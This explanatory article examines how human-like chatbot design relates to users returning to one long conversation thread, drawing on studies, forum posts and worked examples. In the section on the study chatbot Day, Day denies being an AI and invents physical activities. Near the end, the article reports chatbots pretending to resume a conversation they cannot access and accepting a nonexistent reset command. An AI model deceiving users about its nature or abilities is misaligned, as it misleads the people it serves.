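# Human-Like Chatbot Design and the Habit of Keeping One Long Conversation

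## What a chatbot thread is and what human-like design means

A chatbot is a computer program that people use by conversing with it. The best-known ones today, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text until the models can continue almost any piece of writing, including a dialogue. Chatbot apps usually list past conversations, called threads, and have a button for starting a new one. Some people start a new thread for every question, while others return to the same one for weeks or months.

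One proposed reason for staying in a thread is that chatbots resemble people. They write "I", refer back to what the user told them, express sympathy and ask questions. A user who starts to feel that they are talking to somebody may want to continue that conversation instead of starting a new one. The idea is plausible but has very little direct evidence. Several studies show that human-like design increases how much people interact with a chatbot, but no known experiment has varied human-likeness while letting users choose between continuing an old thread and opening a new one.

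### What happens when a user sends a message

When a user presses "send", the app gives the model the whole stored thread with the new message at the end. The app then adds the model's reply to the thread, and the model keeps nothing. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, calls the service "stateless" by default, meaning that every request has to include the full conversation history. OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless".

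Suppose a user writes that her sister Maya is allergic to nuts and asks for a cake recipe, and the chatbot replies with a lemon sponge. Her message and the reply make up one turn, which some studies call a chat round. Next she asks how long it keeps. This second request contains three messages (her first message, the recipe and the new question), so the model can answer about lemon sponge although she wrote only "it". In the third turn she asks whether she can put marzipan on top. The request now contains five messages, including the one about the allergy, and the reply warns her that marzipan contains almonds and that Maya should not eat it. The model has now processed the sentence about Maya three times, once for each request, but to the user the reply looks like it came from a considerate person who remembered her sister.

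The *n*th request in a thread contains 2*n* − 1 messages, so the last request in a thread of forty turns contains 79. If the user instead opens a new thread and asks only whether marzipan would be all right on top, the model receives that question without the earlier messages about the cake and the sister.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compares a language model to a mathematical function that takes in text, returns a continuation, and is the same afterwards. He has heard from people who wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot. The model is a large file of numbers, and tens of thousands of identical servers can run copies of it without altering it. Companies may use stored chats to train a later model, but they do so in a separate process, not during the conversation. Any continuity in a thread comes from its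 text, so a programmer can even write the chatbot's earlier replies by hand, as Anthropic points out, and the model will continue from there.

Both companies now let programmers leave the history on the provider's servers, so the app needs to send only the new message. The model still has to process the old messages, though, and OpenAI still charges for all of them as input. According to *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026), editing an old message in ChatGPT or Claude creates a second branch of the conversation and leaves the first unchanged.

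### Where a thread ends, and what crosses into the next one

The most text a model can take in at once is its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a "working memory" and distinguishes from the text the model was trained on. The window has to hold the thread, any instructions or documents the app adds, and the reply. Providers measure it in tokens, which are short pieces of text; Willison puts a token at about three quarters of a word. Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, which is more than most people will ever type to a chatbot.

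Users who reach the limit can continue the thread if the app drops the oldest messages or uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the thread with a summary. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that the Claude app compacts threads automatically for paying users who have code execution switched on, and that their conversations can then continue "indefinitely in most cases". Running out of room is mostly no longer a reason for these users to open a new thread.

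Since 2024, the big chatbots have gained cross-chat memory, which carries facts or summaries from earlier threads into later ones. In the early ChatGPT version, as Willison describes it, the chatbot recorded short notes, and the app added them, hidden from the user, to the text of future conversations. With a note about Maya's allergy, the chatbot might answer the marzipan question sensibly even in a new thread.

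Today's versions are broader. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the feature may draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps, but warns that it does not retain every detail. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory that is on by default for individual accounts and that users can switch off entirely or for a single chat. So a new thread starts blank only when cross-chat memory is off or contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, it starts with a rough summary of the user, while the old thread still holds the conversation word for word, or as much of it as fits.

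### What makers build and what users attribute

People use the term "anthropomorphic chatbots" in two senses. Anthropomorphic design is the set of features a maker uses to make a system look, sound or behave like a person, while anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of feelings, intentions or other human qualities to something nonhuman. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report from the American advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the example of a car that seems wilful because it won't start. Nobody designed the car to seem that way. The report also lists design features that encourage anthropomorphism in chatbots, from first-person pronouns to voices and faces, and argues that companies could remove any feature they can add. Public Citizen is campaigning against those features, but the distinction holds whether or not one agrees with the campaign. Users may feel nothing for a chatbot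 with every feature on the list, or grow fond of a plain text box, so an experiment that changes the design still has to measure how users perceived the change.

The bare text box has a famous precedent in ELIZA, a program that answered typed sentences in the manner of a psychotherapist. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the mid-1960s, though *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he did not intend it as a chatbot. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program scanned a sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up around it, and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. For example, it answered "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". The largest vocabulary he had tried contained about fifty keywords.

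ELIZA also had almost no memory. It discarded each sentence after answering it, but stored reworked copies of some sentences containing "my" and could print one later, when the user typed something without a keyword. In Weizenbaum's sample dialogue, the user says early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The question reads like a therapist's insight. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that this reply was the only real continuity in the conversation. Every other reply responded only to the line just before it, so readers supplied any other connection themselves.

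Weizenbaum reported that some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Writers still call this readiness to see a mind behind a program's words the "ELIZA effect." These stories are weak evidence, however. Weizenbaum told first-time users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so they were partly following his instructions, and the secretary's request was a single incident. It shows that she wanted privacy, but nobody recorded whether she ever wanted to resume the conversation.

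Better-controlled work came in the 1990s from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two communication researchers at Stanford. They started from the idea, known as "computers are social actors", that people follow the same social rules with computers as with each other. In one pair of experiments, with 30 participants each, Nass and colleagues had people do a task with a computer and then rate its performance. Some gave their ratings to that same computer, some to an identical computer, and some on paper. People gave kinder ratings when the computer they were rating was also the one asking, whether it used on-screen text or speech. Participants in such studies firmly deny that they were being polite, so the behaviour does not seem to require any belief that the machine has feelings. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reported similar effects in people who knew computers well, so the behaviour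 did not depend on ignorance of computers either. Reeves and Nass's book *The Media Equation* (1996) summarised the research programme as "media equals real life".

These findings support the view that people readily treat a machine as a social partner. But the studies used plain text on 1990s computers, and if nearly everybody responds socially to almost any machine that uses words, adding warmth or a name may affect long threads less than one would expect.

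### The claim, link by link

The claim is that human-like cues lead users to perceive a partner, that perceiving a partner makes them want continuity, and that wanting continuity brings them back to one thread. ELIZA and the Stanford experiments provide evidence about the first step but very little about the other two.

The last link is weaker than it looks, because friendships continue across separate letters and phone calls. Wanting continuity with a chatbot is a reason to reuse a thread only if the user feels that the chatbot is somehow in that thread. Some users seem to feel this. The writer James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* (2026), recounts how the biologist Richard Dawkins befriended Claude, renamed it Claudia, and supposed that a separate Claude comes into being whenever somebody starts a new conversation. Someone who believes this would meet a stranger in each new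 thread. Another user may think of ChatGPT as the same acquaintance in every thread, especially with cross-chat memory on. That user could be just as fond of the chatbot and still open a new thread every morning.

Some users return to an old thread because it contains their half-finished tax return. They reuse threads without going through any of the earlier steps in the chain.

### Four measures of "using a chatbot more"

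Studies often report that some feature made people use a chatbot more. "More use" can mean at least four things, only two of which concern threads.

- **Turns per session**: how long people talk at a sitting. A session is a stretch of use without a long pause, and researchers have to decide how long a pause ends one.
- **Number of sessions**: how often people come back to the chatbot at all, in whatever thread.
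- **Thread reuse**: returning to an existing thread in a later session when a new one could have been opened. If an app allows only one thread, going back to it does not count, because the user had no choice.
- **Largest-thread share**: the fraction of a user's messages that fall in that user's longest thread.

Two invented users, Ana and Ben, each send 400 messages over two months, in 40 sessions of ten messages. Ana uses a single thread throughout, while Ben opens a new one for each session.

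| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 400 | 400 |
| Threads | 1 | 40 |
| Turns per session | 10 | 10 |
| Number of sessions | 40 | 40 |
| Thread reuse (sessions after the first) | 39 of 39 | 0 of 39 |
| Largest-thread share | 100% | 2.5% |

A company that counted only messages and visits could not tell them apart. Suppose the maker redesigns the chatbot to ask a friendly question at the end of each reply, and Ben's sessions grow from ten turns to fifteen. He now sends 600 messages, 50 per cent more than before, and the redesign would count as a success in a study of engagement. His thread reuse is still zero, and his largest-thread share still 2.5 per cent.

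A person can also score high on one thread measure and low on the other. If Ana had kept four threads of equal size, she would still have returned to an existing thread in 36 of her 39 later sessions, but her largest-thread share would have dropped to 25 per cent. Ben could raise his share to 75 per cent without ever returning to a thread, by typing 300 messages in one thread in a single night and spreading the other 100 over ten new threads. A person who asked a chatbot one question and never came back has a largest-thread share of 100 per cent.

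## The features that make a chatbot seem like a person

A user can be fond of a chatbot and still open a new thread every morning, so we should ask both what a human-like feature leads people to believe about the chatbot and whether it suggests that they have talked to this particular chatbot before.

### Four groups of cues

Researchers use the word "cues" for features that make a chatbot seem like a person. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) lists nineteen, including the word "my" and an android's face. The cues that don't involve a robot body fit into four groups: identity, expression, interaction and medium.

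Identity cues make a chatbot seem like a particular person. The most common are a name and the word "I", but some chatbots also have invented life stories, such as having lived in Shanghai when younger. A user may infer from these cues that a single speaker is producing all the sentences. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to such cues in 2023, after ChatGPT apologised that it could not help with a request. According to a New York Times article excerpted on the website FlowingData, he wanted it to state instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* also objects, partly on the grounds that "I" belongs to speakers with memories and "a reliable, continuing identity".

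That probably overstates how much users read into a pronoun that appears in nearly every reply. A chatbot's own name isn't specific to a thread either, since Claude is called Claude in all of them. But a name the user made up, like Richard Dawkins's "Claudia", is missing from a new thread unless cross-chat memory carries it over. Some makers also limit identity cues. Claude's directives include one to "never claim to be human", according to Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026).

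Expression cues are displays of warmth and claims of feeling. They range from "happy to help!", an example in *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), to "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well". Users may infer that the chatbot has emotions and cares about them. Most of these phrases concern only the present moment, but "You're my best friend" implies a lasting relationship, and "I feel lonely when you're not around" implies that somebody is waiting between visits.

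Interaction cues come from how the conversation proceeds. Moving dots while a reply loads suggest that somebody is typing, but not that the same person was there yesterday. A follow-up question suggests curiosity and leaves the conversation unfinished, which may be enough to make the user reply again. References to earlier talk are the clearest sign of a lasting partner, because "I remember you telling me" implies that the same listener was there before. Bhat and Long, two researchers at Northwestern University who audited the design of leading chatbots, argue that simulated typing, memory recall and an affirming tone create an illusion of care.

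The last group of features is the medium, meaning a voice or a face. Ball (2026) notes in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that companies engineer synthetic voices to sound human. A familiar voice suggests someone the user knows. Akbulut and colleagues review research on voice assistants in which users who felt close to their assistant were reluctant to swap it for an equally capable one. This lasting attachment was to a product rather than a conversation.

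A chatbot keeps its name, voice, face and general manner when a user starts a new chat. The new chat may lack cues that developed in the old one, such as a nickname, a running joke or a question about last week's job interview. If human-like design does keep people in one conversation, these cues are the most likely cause, though cross-chat memory weakens even their effect.

*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) divides human-like cues into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive, and grades each kind from low to high. This scheme suits a designer deciding how strong to make a cue. It is less useful for studying long conversations because it does not separate cues that suggest a lasting partner from those that don't.

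### The same answer in two styles

Suppose the woman who baked the lemon sponge returns to her thread a week later and complains that the cake came out dry. A plain answer might be:

> Overbaking is the most likely cause. You could check the cake five minutes earlier next time. Ground almonds keep a sponge moist, but Maya can't have them because of her nut allergy.

A human-like answer with the same advice might be:

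> Oh no, I'm sorry to hear that! I'd guess it was in the oven a bit too long, so you could try checking it five minutes earlier. Ground almonds would keep it moist, but I remember that Maya can't have nuts. Did she like it anyway?

| Human-like wording | Plain counterpart | Cue | Suggests a lasting partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, I'm sorry to hear that!" | None | Expression: claim of feeling | No |
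| "I'd guess" | "the most likely cause" | Identity: "I" | Barely |
| "I remember that Maya can't have nuts" | "unsuitable for Maya because of her nut allergy" | Interaction: reference to earlier talk | Yes |
| "Did she like it anyway?" | None | Interaction: follow-up question | Somewhat, since it shows interest in her sister |

Both answers use the allergy, but only the second presents it as a personal memory. An experiment comparing a chatbot that can access old messages with one that can't would therefore change both how useful the chatbot is and how much it seems like an old friend. A cleaner test would give both versions the old messages and vary only the wording.

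### Where the cues come from

Some cues come from the interface, such as the typing dots, the voice and the picture. Others come from the system prompt, the instructions that a maker adds before the user's first message, which can set a name or a persona. But many come from training. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people write about their feelings and their lives. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis which found that a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained statements that would sound human-like from a machine, such as having cried at a film. Later training to make a model helpful and harmless can unintentionally add more cues.

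Public Citizen argues that companies can remove any feature they can add. That is easy to accept for typing dots, but a habit of sympathising is harder to remove because it runs through the training data, so building a plain chatbot takes work.

Users' prompts also bring out human-like cues. In *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools*, Maeda (2025) gave about a hundred prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Some were interview questions, such as whether the chatbot could experience emotions. Others imitated everyday tasks, first as a plain request, then with a role for the chatbot, such as best friend, and then with an emotional detail added to that. Maeda coded the replies for words that implied thought, agency, bodily or emotional experience, or a relationship with the user.

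All four assistants ended every reply with an invitation to continue, such as "Just let me know!" They denied having emotions, yet described themselves as "confident" when Maeda asked whether they were sure. Copilot wrote that it had no feelings but found its role "quite fulfilling". It also used emojis. Claude was more formal, and when asked about its relationship with the user, it replied that the two were "not friends in any real sense".

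The wording of the prompt made a large difference to the replies. A request to brainstorm a character for a story produced a list of things to consider. Adding "like how friends talk to each other" to the same request produced "Hmm, let me think" and "Ooh, I've got an idea". When the prompt mentioned tiredness and asked for comfort, the replies became more sympathetic.

This complicates the claim that human-like design leads to long threads. People who confide in a chatbot get warmer replies, and they may also be more likely to keep one thread for months. Warm replies and long threads could therefore occur together even if warmth had no effect on length. Maeda's walkthrough cannot settle this because it involved no ordinary users and each prompt was entered in a new window, where replies could not refer to earlier conversation. The assistants have also changed since then, and only chat records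 can show how often ChatGPT presents itself as human-like in real use.

### Why people respond to the cues

The same chatbot can seem like a friend to one user and a search engine to another. The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a well-known explanation for such differences, the three-factor theory.

The first factor is knowledge about humans, known in the theory as "elicited agent knowledge." People know more about people than about any other kind of agent, and they apply that knowledge to whatever reminds them of a person. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me?*, Epley gives eyes and a voice as examples of such reminders. Anthropomorphic design affects this factor more directly than the others.

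The second factor, "effectance motivation", is the wish to understand, predict and control the things one deals with. When a machine behaves oddly, people can explain its behavior by supposing that it wants something. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reported in *Making sense by making sentient* that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. This could work against keeping one long conversation with a chatbot, because a user who has learned its habits over several months may have less need than a newcomer to suppose it has a mind.

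The third is "sociality motivation", the need for company. People who lack company look for connection around them and, as *Anthropomorphism of Robots* puts it, "invent those connections when necessary". Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who were thinking about their own loneliness rated a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like.

A chatbot's maker controls its human-like cues but not how lonely or puzzled the user is, so the theory predicts that the same design will affect different people very differently. The theory also gives researchers a reason to measure loneliness, since lonely people may both see the chatbot as more like a person and have more time to spend with it. However, the theory is about when people attribute human qualities, and it makes no prediction about whether they will then stay in one thread.

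### Treating a chatbot as human in order to get better answers

People can also behave socially towards a chatbot for practical reasons. Gibbons, in *The 4 Degrees of Anthropomorphism of Generative AI*, describes a study by Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy on user experience, of professionals and students who used ChatGPT in their daily work. Gibbons and two co-authors distinguish four overlapping degrees:

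- **Courtesy** is writing "please" or "good morning". One participant who greeted the chatbot and wished it goodbye could not explain why.
- **Reinforcement** is praising a good answer or scolding a bad one.
- **Roleplay** is asking the chatbot to act as somebody, for example a senior project manager, usually in the hope of a more expert answer.
- **Companionship** is relying on the chatbot as an emotional being that can sustain a relationship. For this degree, the article draws on other researchers' study of a Reddit forum for users of Replika, a companion chatbot.

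The article distinguishes between a functional role for such behaviour, where people expect better results, and a connection role, where they want a more pleasant experience. Roleplay is mostly functional, although it looks more personal than saying "please". Reinforcement can serve either role. One participant, who was designing a survey, told ChatGPT that it had done a "pretty good job" because she wanted it to register her approval and remember that she liked the tone.

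She was partly right, since her praise stays in the thread. This gave her a sensible reason, unrelated to friendship, to continue there. A researcher who took her compliment as a sign of attachment would have misread her. Counting thank-yous in chat records is a poor way to find out who regards the chatbot as a partner, and questionnaires would need to ask about motives too.

### Visible thinking made a chatbot seem warmer

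Some chatbots now display a short "thinking" text before they answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested how this text affects people's impressions. Each of the 234 participants described two problems to a chatbot in random order: a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had caused them difficult feelings. For five seconds before each reply, one group saw a thought about emotional support, such as that the chatbot aimed to provide a safe environment. A second group saw a thought about expertise, and a third saw none. The instructions for generating the replies were the same in all groups.

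| Average rating | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Wish to talk to it again (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

The group that saw the chatbot's emotional thoughts rated it higher on responsiveness, overall empathy and warmth than the group that saw no thoughts (*p* = 0.008 for warmth). The group that saw expert thoughts rated it higher than the no-thoughts group on understanding and trust. Both groups that saw thoughts also had a five-second pause, which some participants liked because it seemed to show care. The pause may explain part of these differences, but it cannot explain why emotional thoughts scored ten points higher than expert ones on responsiveness,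 since both came with the same pause.

The last row matters most for threads, but its differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). A gap of half a point could be real and show up in a larger study, but this experiment gives no firm evidence that a warmer chatbot makes people want to come back. It gives even less evidence about returning to the same thread, because each conversation was only one message and one reply.

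Some participants disliked the emotional thoughts and called them "patronizing" or "weird". Others found that the answers fell short of what the displayed thoughts had led them to expect. One had expected a much more empathetic and personal reply after reading the thought, but got the same neutral advice as everybody else.

### A month with Day

For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day. Its 22 users averaged 168 messages across nine sessions over 26 days. Some of Day's human-like cues came from its system prompt, which told the model to keep a consistent character, refer to past conversations, write casually like a friend, show curiosity and present itself as human. The model also took turns naturally, gave fitting emotional responses and mirrored each user's language without specific instructions to do so.

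At the start of every session, a second model used the participant's whole chat history to write a profile, select memories and set goals for the conversation. Day also followed either a "vertical" strategy, in which it stayed on a topic and kept probing, or a "horizontal" one, in which it got "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants experienced both. In a final interview, each participant reviewed their own chats and excerpts from other people's, then saw the hidden profile and goals.

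Eleven of the 22 participants reported that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, largely because of its questions. One felt pushed and needed "some time to relax". Another felt they were merely responding to Day, "who had more control". Four appreciated the initiative, including one who thought Day was much better than people at asking follow-up questions. In a sense, those who suspected an agenda were right, because there was a list of goals, though a model had written it on the researchers' instructions. Learning this changed how all 22 saw their conversations, but participants still talked about what Day "wanted".

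References to earlier conversation also had mixed effects. Many participants (13) grew more confident and open when Day recalled details about them. One was disturbed by how much it remembered, since "no friend" would remember so much.

Other cues failed to make Day seem like a person. When a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. Five participants objected when Day claimed to have done something physical, such as having just made coffee, and one explained that Day's story about lunch made her feel less immersed. Eight found that Day seemed fake when it returned to the same topics. When Day persisted mechanically, participants changed the subject or ended the session, so a question meant to prolong a conversation can also cut it short.

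The study is good evidence of how people experience these cues, but weaker evidence of what the cues cause. It had no comparison group using a plain chatbot, and which strategy participants got depended on the date. Most participants were young, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. The number of sessions is not very informative, because the study required eight and paid participants for them. It is more impressive that participants talked for an average of 3.4 hours when only 40 minutes were required. The study could not measure thread reuse, because Day's memory covered every session and participants never had to choose between a chatbot that remembered them and one that didn't.

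### When a human face makes things worse

In *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, Tsai and Chuan (2024) found a much larger backfire. In late 2019, they had 168 people in Taiwan talk for at least three minutes to a scripted chatbot on a mock website for Red Bull, the energy drink. Some talked to "Xiao-Luo", which had a human name and face, and others to "the Red Bull bot", which had a product picture. Each bot had a terse version and a chatty one that used emojis, made jokes and asked about the person's day.

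As expected, chattiness raised perceived warmth, from 4.30 to 4.86 on a seven-point scale. The human name and face lowered warmth from 5.33 to 3.83 and ratings of how entertaining the bot was from 5.53 to 3.00. The terse Xiao-Luo was rated the coldest of the four chatbots, at 3.09. Tsai and Chuan suggest that participants enjoyed the contrast between sociable messages and an obvious machine.

The result contradicts earlier findings, and a scripted bot from 2019 is very different from a current assistant, so there is little reason to expect a drop of that size today. The more useful lesson is that the effect of each cue depends on the others. A face raises expectations that the conversation has to meet. Xiao and colleagues likewise warn that people feel discomfort when a system's appearance exceeds its abilities, and recommend matching the strength of the cues to what the system can do. An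 experiment that adds a name, a face and a warm tone at once could therefore find no effect because one cue cancelled another.

### The risks if the cues succeed

Akbulut and colleagues expect most near-term harm to come through trust and emotional attachment. Users who feel close to a chatbot may disclose private information that they cannot take back, let it sway their decisions, or rely on it in a mental health crisis that calls for a professional. They may feel betrayed when it suddenly produces nonsense. They may also feel responsible for its supposed well-being and develop a compulsive need to check on it.

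Akbulut and colleagues' larger fears are that people will retreat from human company, drift into narrower beliefs as chatbots flatter them, and end up lonelier, though they call these risks hypothetical. Xiao and colleagues think the field has focused too much on danger and neglected how human-like design can help with teaching or medical consultations. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since Akbulut and colleagues also want developers to weigh a feature's benefits against its harms before building it in. The compulsion to check on a chatbot is most relevant to long threads, because it would bring people back even when they had nothing to ask.

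## Why people return to one conversation, and other explanations

Someone who sees a chatbot as a partner still needs a reason to return to an old thread instead of starting a new one. The old thread may hold knowledge that the two have built up together. The user may expect to pick up where they stopped, or may feel that a new chat means meeting a stranger. People also return for reasons that don't involve seeing the chatbot as a partner, such as not wanting to retype everything. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, forum posts and experiments on human conversation, so it shows that these reasons exist but not how common each one is.

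### What it costs to change partners

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share their "common ground". People add to it by checking that the other person has understood them well enough for their current purpose, while trying to use as little joint effort as possible. People who share more common ground need fewer words. After a few weeks in one thread, the woman who baked the lemon sponge can type "the usual cake, but for twelve". In a new thread she would have to explain the recipe, the size of the tin and Maya's allergy.

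Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, measured how much of this saving people lose when they change partners. In each of six rounds, a "director" described twelve abstract figures, in a new order, to a partner behind a screen, who had to put an identical set in the same order. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark give an example from their 1986 study, which used the same task. One director first described a figure as someone who "looks like they're trying to climb stairs", and the pair needed 54 words to settle which one it was. By the sixth round, "stair climber" was enough. In the 1992 experiment, each director then repeated the task with a second partner, who had spent the first six rounds in one of four places.

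| Where the second partner had been | Director's words per figure, last round with first partner | Director's words per figure, first round with second partner |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, listening silently | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| In another room, seeing and hearing everything on a monitor | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| In the same room, hearing but unable to see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| In another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

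Directors needed almost four times as many words with a complete newcomer as they had just been using. They had started at 40.7 words with their first partner, so their own practice cut only about ten words. The rest of the reduction depended on what the pair had established together.

In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment, the partner at the monitor had the same information as the one beside the director, and the director knew it. Yet the first round took 128 seconds with the partner at the monitor and 70 with the one beside the director. They conclude that people trust shared knowledge more when the other person took part, even silently, in the conversation that produced it. A chatbot with a summary of an earlier thread may be in a similar position to the partner at the monitor, because the user still has to find out what the summary covers.

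People seem to shorten their descriptions with an AI partner too. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran a similar task with pictures of baskets, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as one of the partners. Human directors shortened their descriptions over four rounds about as steeply with the model as with another human. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points a round between humans but did not improve with the model, so access to the full dialogue history was not enough to make the model a better partner. However, it ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and newer models may do better. Participants also knew only that their partner might be an AI, so they may not have behaved as they would with a chatbot they had chosen to open.

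*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also lists the known problem that the person has to do most of the work of reaching an understanding with the AI. A long thread may therefore contain a lot of the user's work, which is a good reason not to abandon it.

Common ground can explain why a thread becomes valuable even to a user who doesn't feel that the chatbot is somebody. A programmer who thinks of the model as a text function still benefits from writing "the second bug" instead of describing the bug again. Common ground therefore supports the claim about human-like design only if seeing the chatbot as a partner makes people value the thread more than its practical use would justify.

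### One partner per thread, or one in all of them

People expect a conversation partner to keep using the wording they agreed on, and they expect this less of a newcomer. *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003) describes an experiment in which a speaker and a listener settled on an expression for an object. If the same speaker then used a new expression, the listener was slower to look at the object than if a new speaker used that expression.

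With chatbots, this depends on who the user thinks they are talking to. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a single acquaintance will be annoyed when a new thread has no record of Maya. One such user posted a request on OpenAI's forum titled *ChatGPT should retain conversation history across sessions for a more human-like experience*. The user wrote that having to remind the chatbot of things made their interactions "feel less human", and compared it to meeting OpenAI's developers every day and hearing them ask what ChatGPT is. *MemUse* (2026), an analysis of 1,270 chat sessions, found that when users referred to earlier topics, long replies that ignored those references were associated with lower satisfaction. This suggests that people expect to resume where they stopped, but it doesn't show that they expect to do so in the same thread.

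Other users think of each thread as a different individual. In *Issue with Conversation Duration Limit*, a discussion on the same forum, ChatGPT users complained that the app had closed their threads at a maximum length. One had spent a week building a companion for a grandmother. The thread stopped after 1,300 "interactions", and a new chat with the whole history attached ran "like a 'new person'". Another user felt that every thread had its own character, "like an AI thumbprint", with some sharper and others more formal. For these people, copying the facts into a new thread didn't bring back the same partner, and a few described the closed thread as a death.

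But moving to a new conversation is just as natural. Another user in the forum discussion was on a fifth thread with "the same personality" after more than a million words, and saved each finished conversation as a file for the next chat to search. FlowingData's *falling in love with a chatbot* (2025) excerpts a newspaper story about a woman who kept her ChatGPT boyfriend, Leo, through successive versions, although each one lost details of their relationship. Length limits forced both users to move, so they may have preferred to stay, but their cases show that a strong sense of a partner can survive a change of thread.

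### Apps that offer only one thread

WhatsApp and similar apps keep one thread for each contact, so people who have used them for years are used to reopening the same thread whenever they message a friend. If they treat a chatbot as another contact, they may keep returning to one conversation with it out of habit, without being especially fond of it.

Some messaging apps keep all of a person's messages with a chatbot in one thread, so people have no alternative to returning to it. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot through WhatsApp, which has no button for starting a new conversation with it. The researchers used a language model to divide each teacher's messages into conversations by purpose, and treated any gap of more than 48 hours as a break. By this count, 66 per cent of queries started a new conversation. The teachers mostly asked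 separate questions, but the app stored them all in one thread. A researcher who looked only at the stored threads would have found that every teacher had 100 per cent of their messages in a single thread, and might have wrongly concluded that the teachers preferred to keep one conversation.

### Effort, files and habit

Where users do have a choice, many reasons for staying are practical. For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) questioned eight heavy chatbot users, and later 24 other people who were about to test a new chat interface. One of the 24 usually worked in "one long thread". Others divided big tasks among several chats, and one planned the task in a first chat, then opened a new one for each part.

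One of the eight heavy users called copying everything into a new chat "a five-minute tax" on trying a different approach. Some avoided the copying by trying the new approach in the old thread, but that caused problems too. One user's chat came to look like "a graveyard of half-finished ideas", and another typed "BRANCH:" into the conversation to mark where a new idea began. A third regularly kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open.

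Threads also keep files, drafts and instructions together, although these can be hard to find. One participant complained of spending half their time scrolling up to find a file they had just uploaded. Another sometimes asked for the same code again because finding the first version took too long. Six of the eight participants copied important results into separate documents, which makes a thread easier to leave.

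Amin and colleagues also provide some evidence of inertia. Their new interface showed the conversation as a map, but one participant never used it and "just scrolled up" as usual, out of "force of habits". This is evidence of inertia in how people move around a thread, not in whether they return to it. Whether inertia lengthens threads probably depends on whether the app opens on the last conversation, which users can continue without effort, or on an empty page, where they can just as easily start a new one.

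These accounts don't prove that feelings are unimportant, because the questions were about complex tasks and gave people little reason to mention friendship. People can also hold practical and social views of a chatbot at the same time. A fiction writer on OpenAI's forum described the chatbot in human terms, complaining that it had the "mind of a toddler", but wanted "just one chat" to avoid explaining the story again and again.

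### Mistakes about what a thread remembers

Some people may keep one thread because they misunderstand how threads work. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such misunderstandings in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that had no user accounts or cross-chat memory. Language models screened 11,429 conversations containing Python code for signs that users expected something the chatbot couldn't do, and the researchers checked the flagged conversations by hand. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of these contained at least one of eight possible misconceptions.

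The most common expectation, found in 221 conversations, was that the chatbot could read web pages. Only eight conversations involved memory of an earlier one. In one of these, a user wanted to finish code that "you and i were working on earlier" and became frustrated when the chatbot treated it as new. Another user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The chatbot had no access to that conversation but replied, "Would you like to continue our conversation?"

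Someone who mistakenly believes that the chatbot remembers everything they tell it has no reason to look for the thread where they mentioned something, so this belief leads people away from old threads.

Five other conversations fit better. Their users tried to start fresh with a reset command, usually "clear". One user received the reply "Understood!" and moved on to a new coding topic. None of the five users learned that the command did not exist, and the old messages still went to the model with every request.

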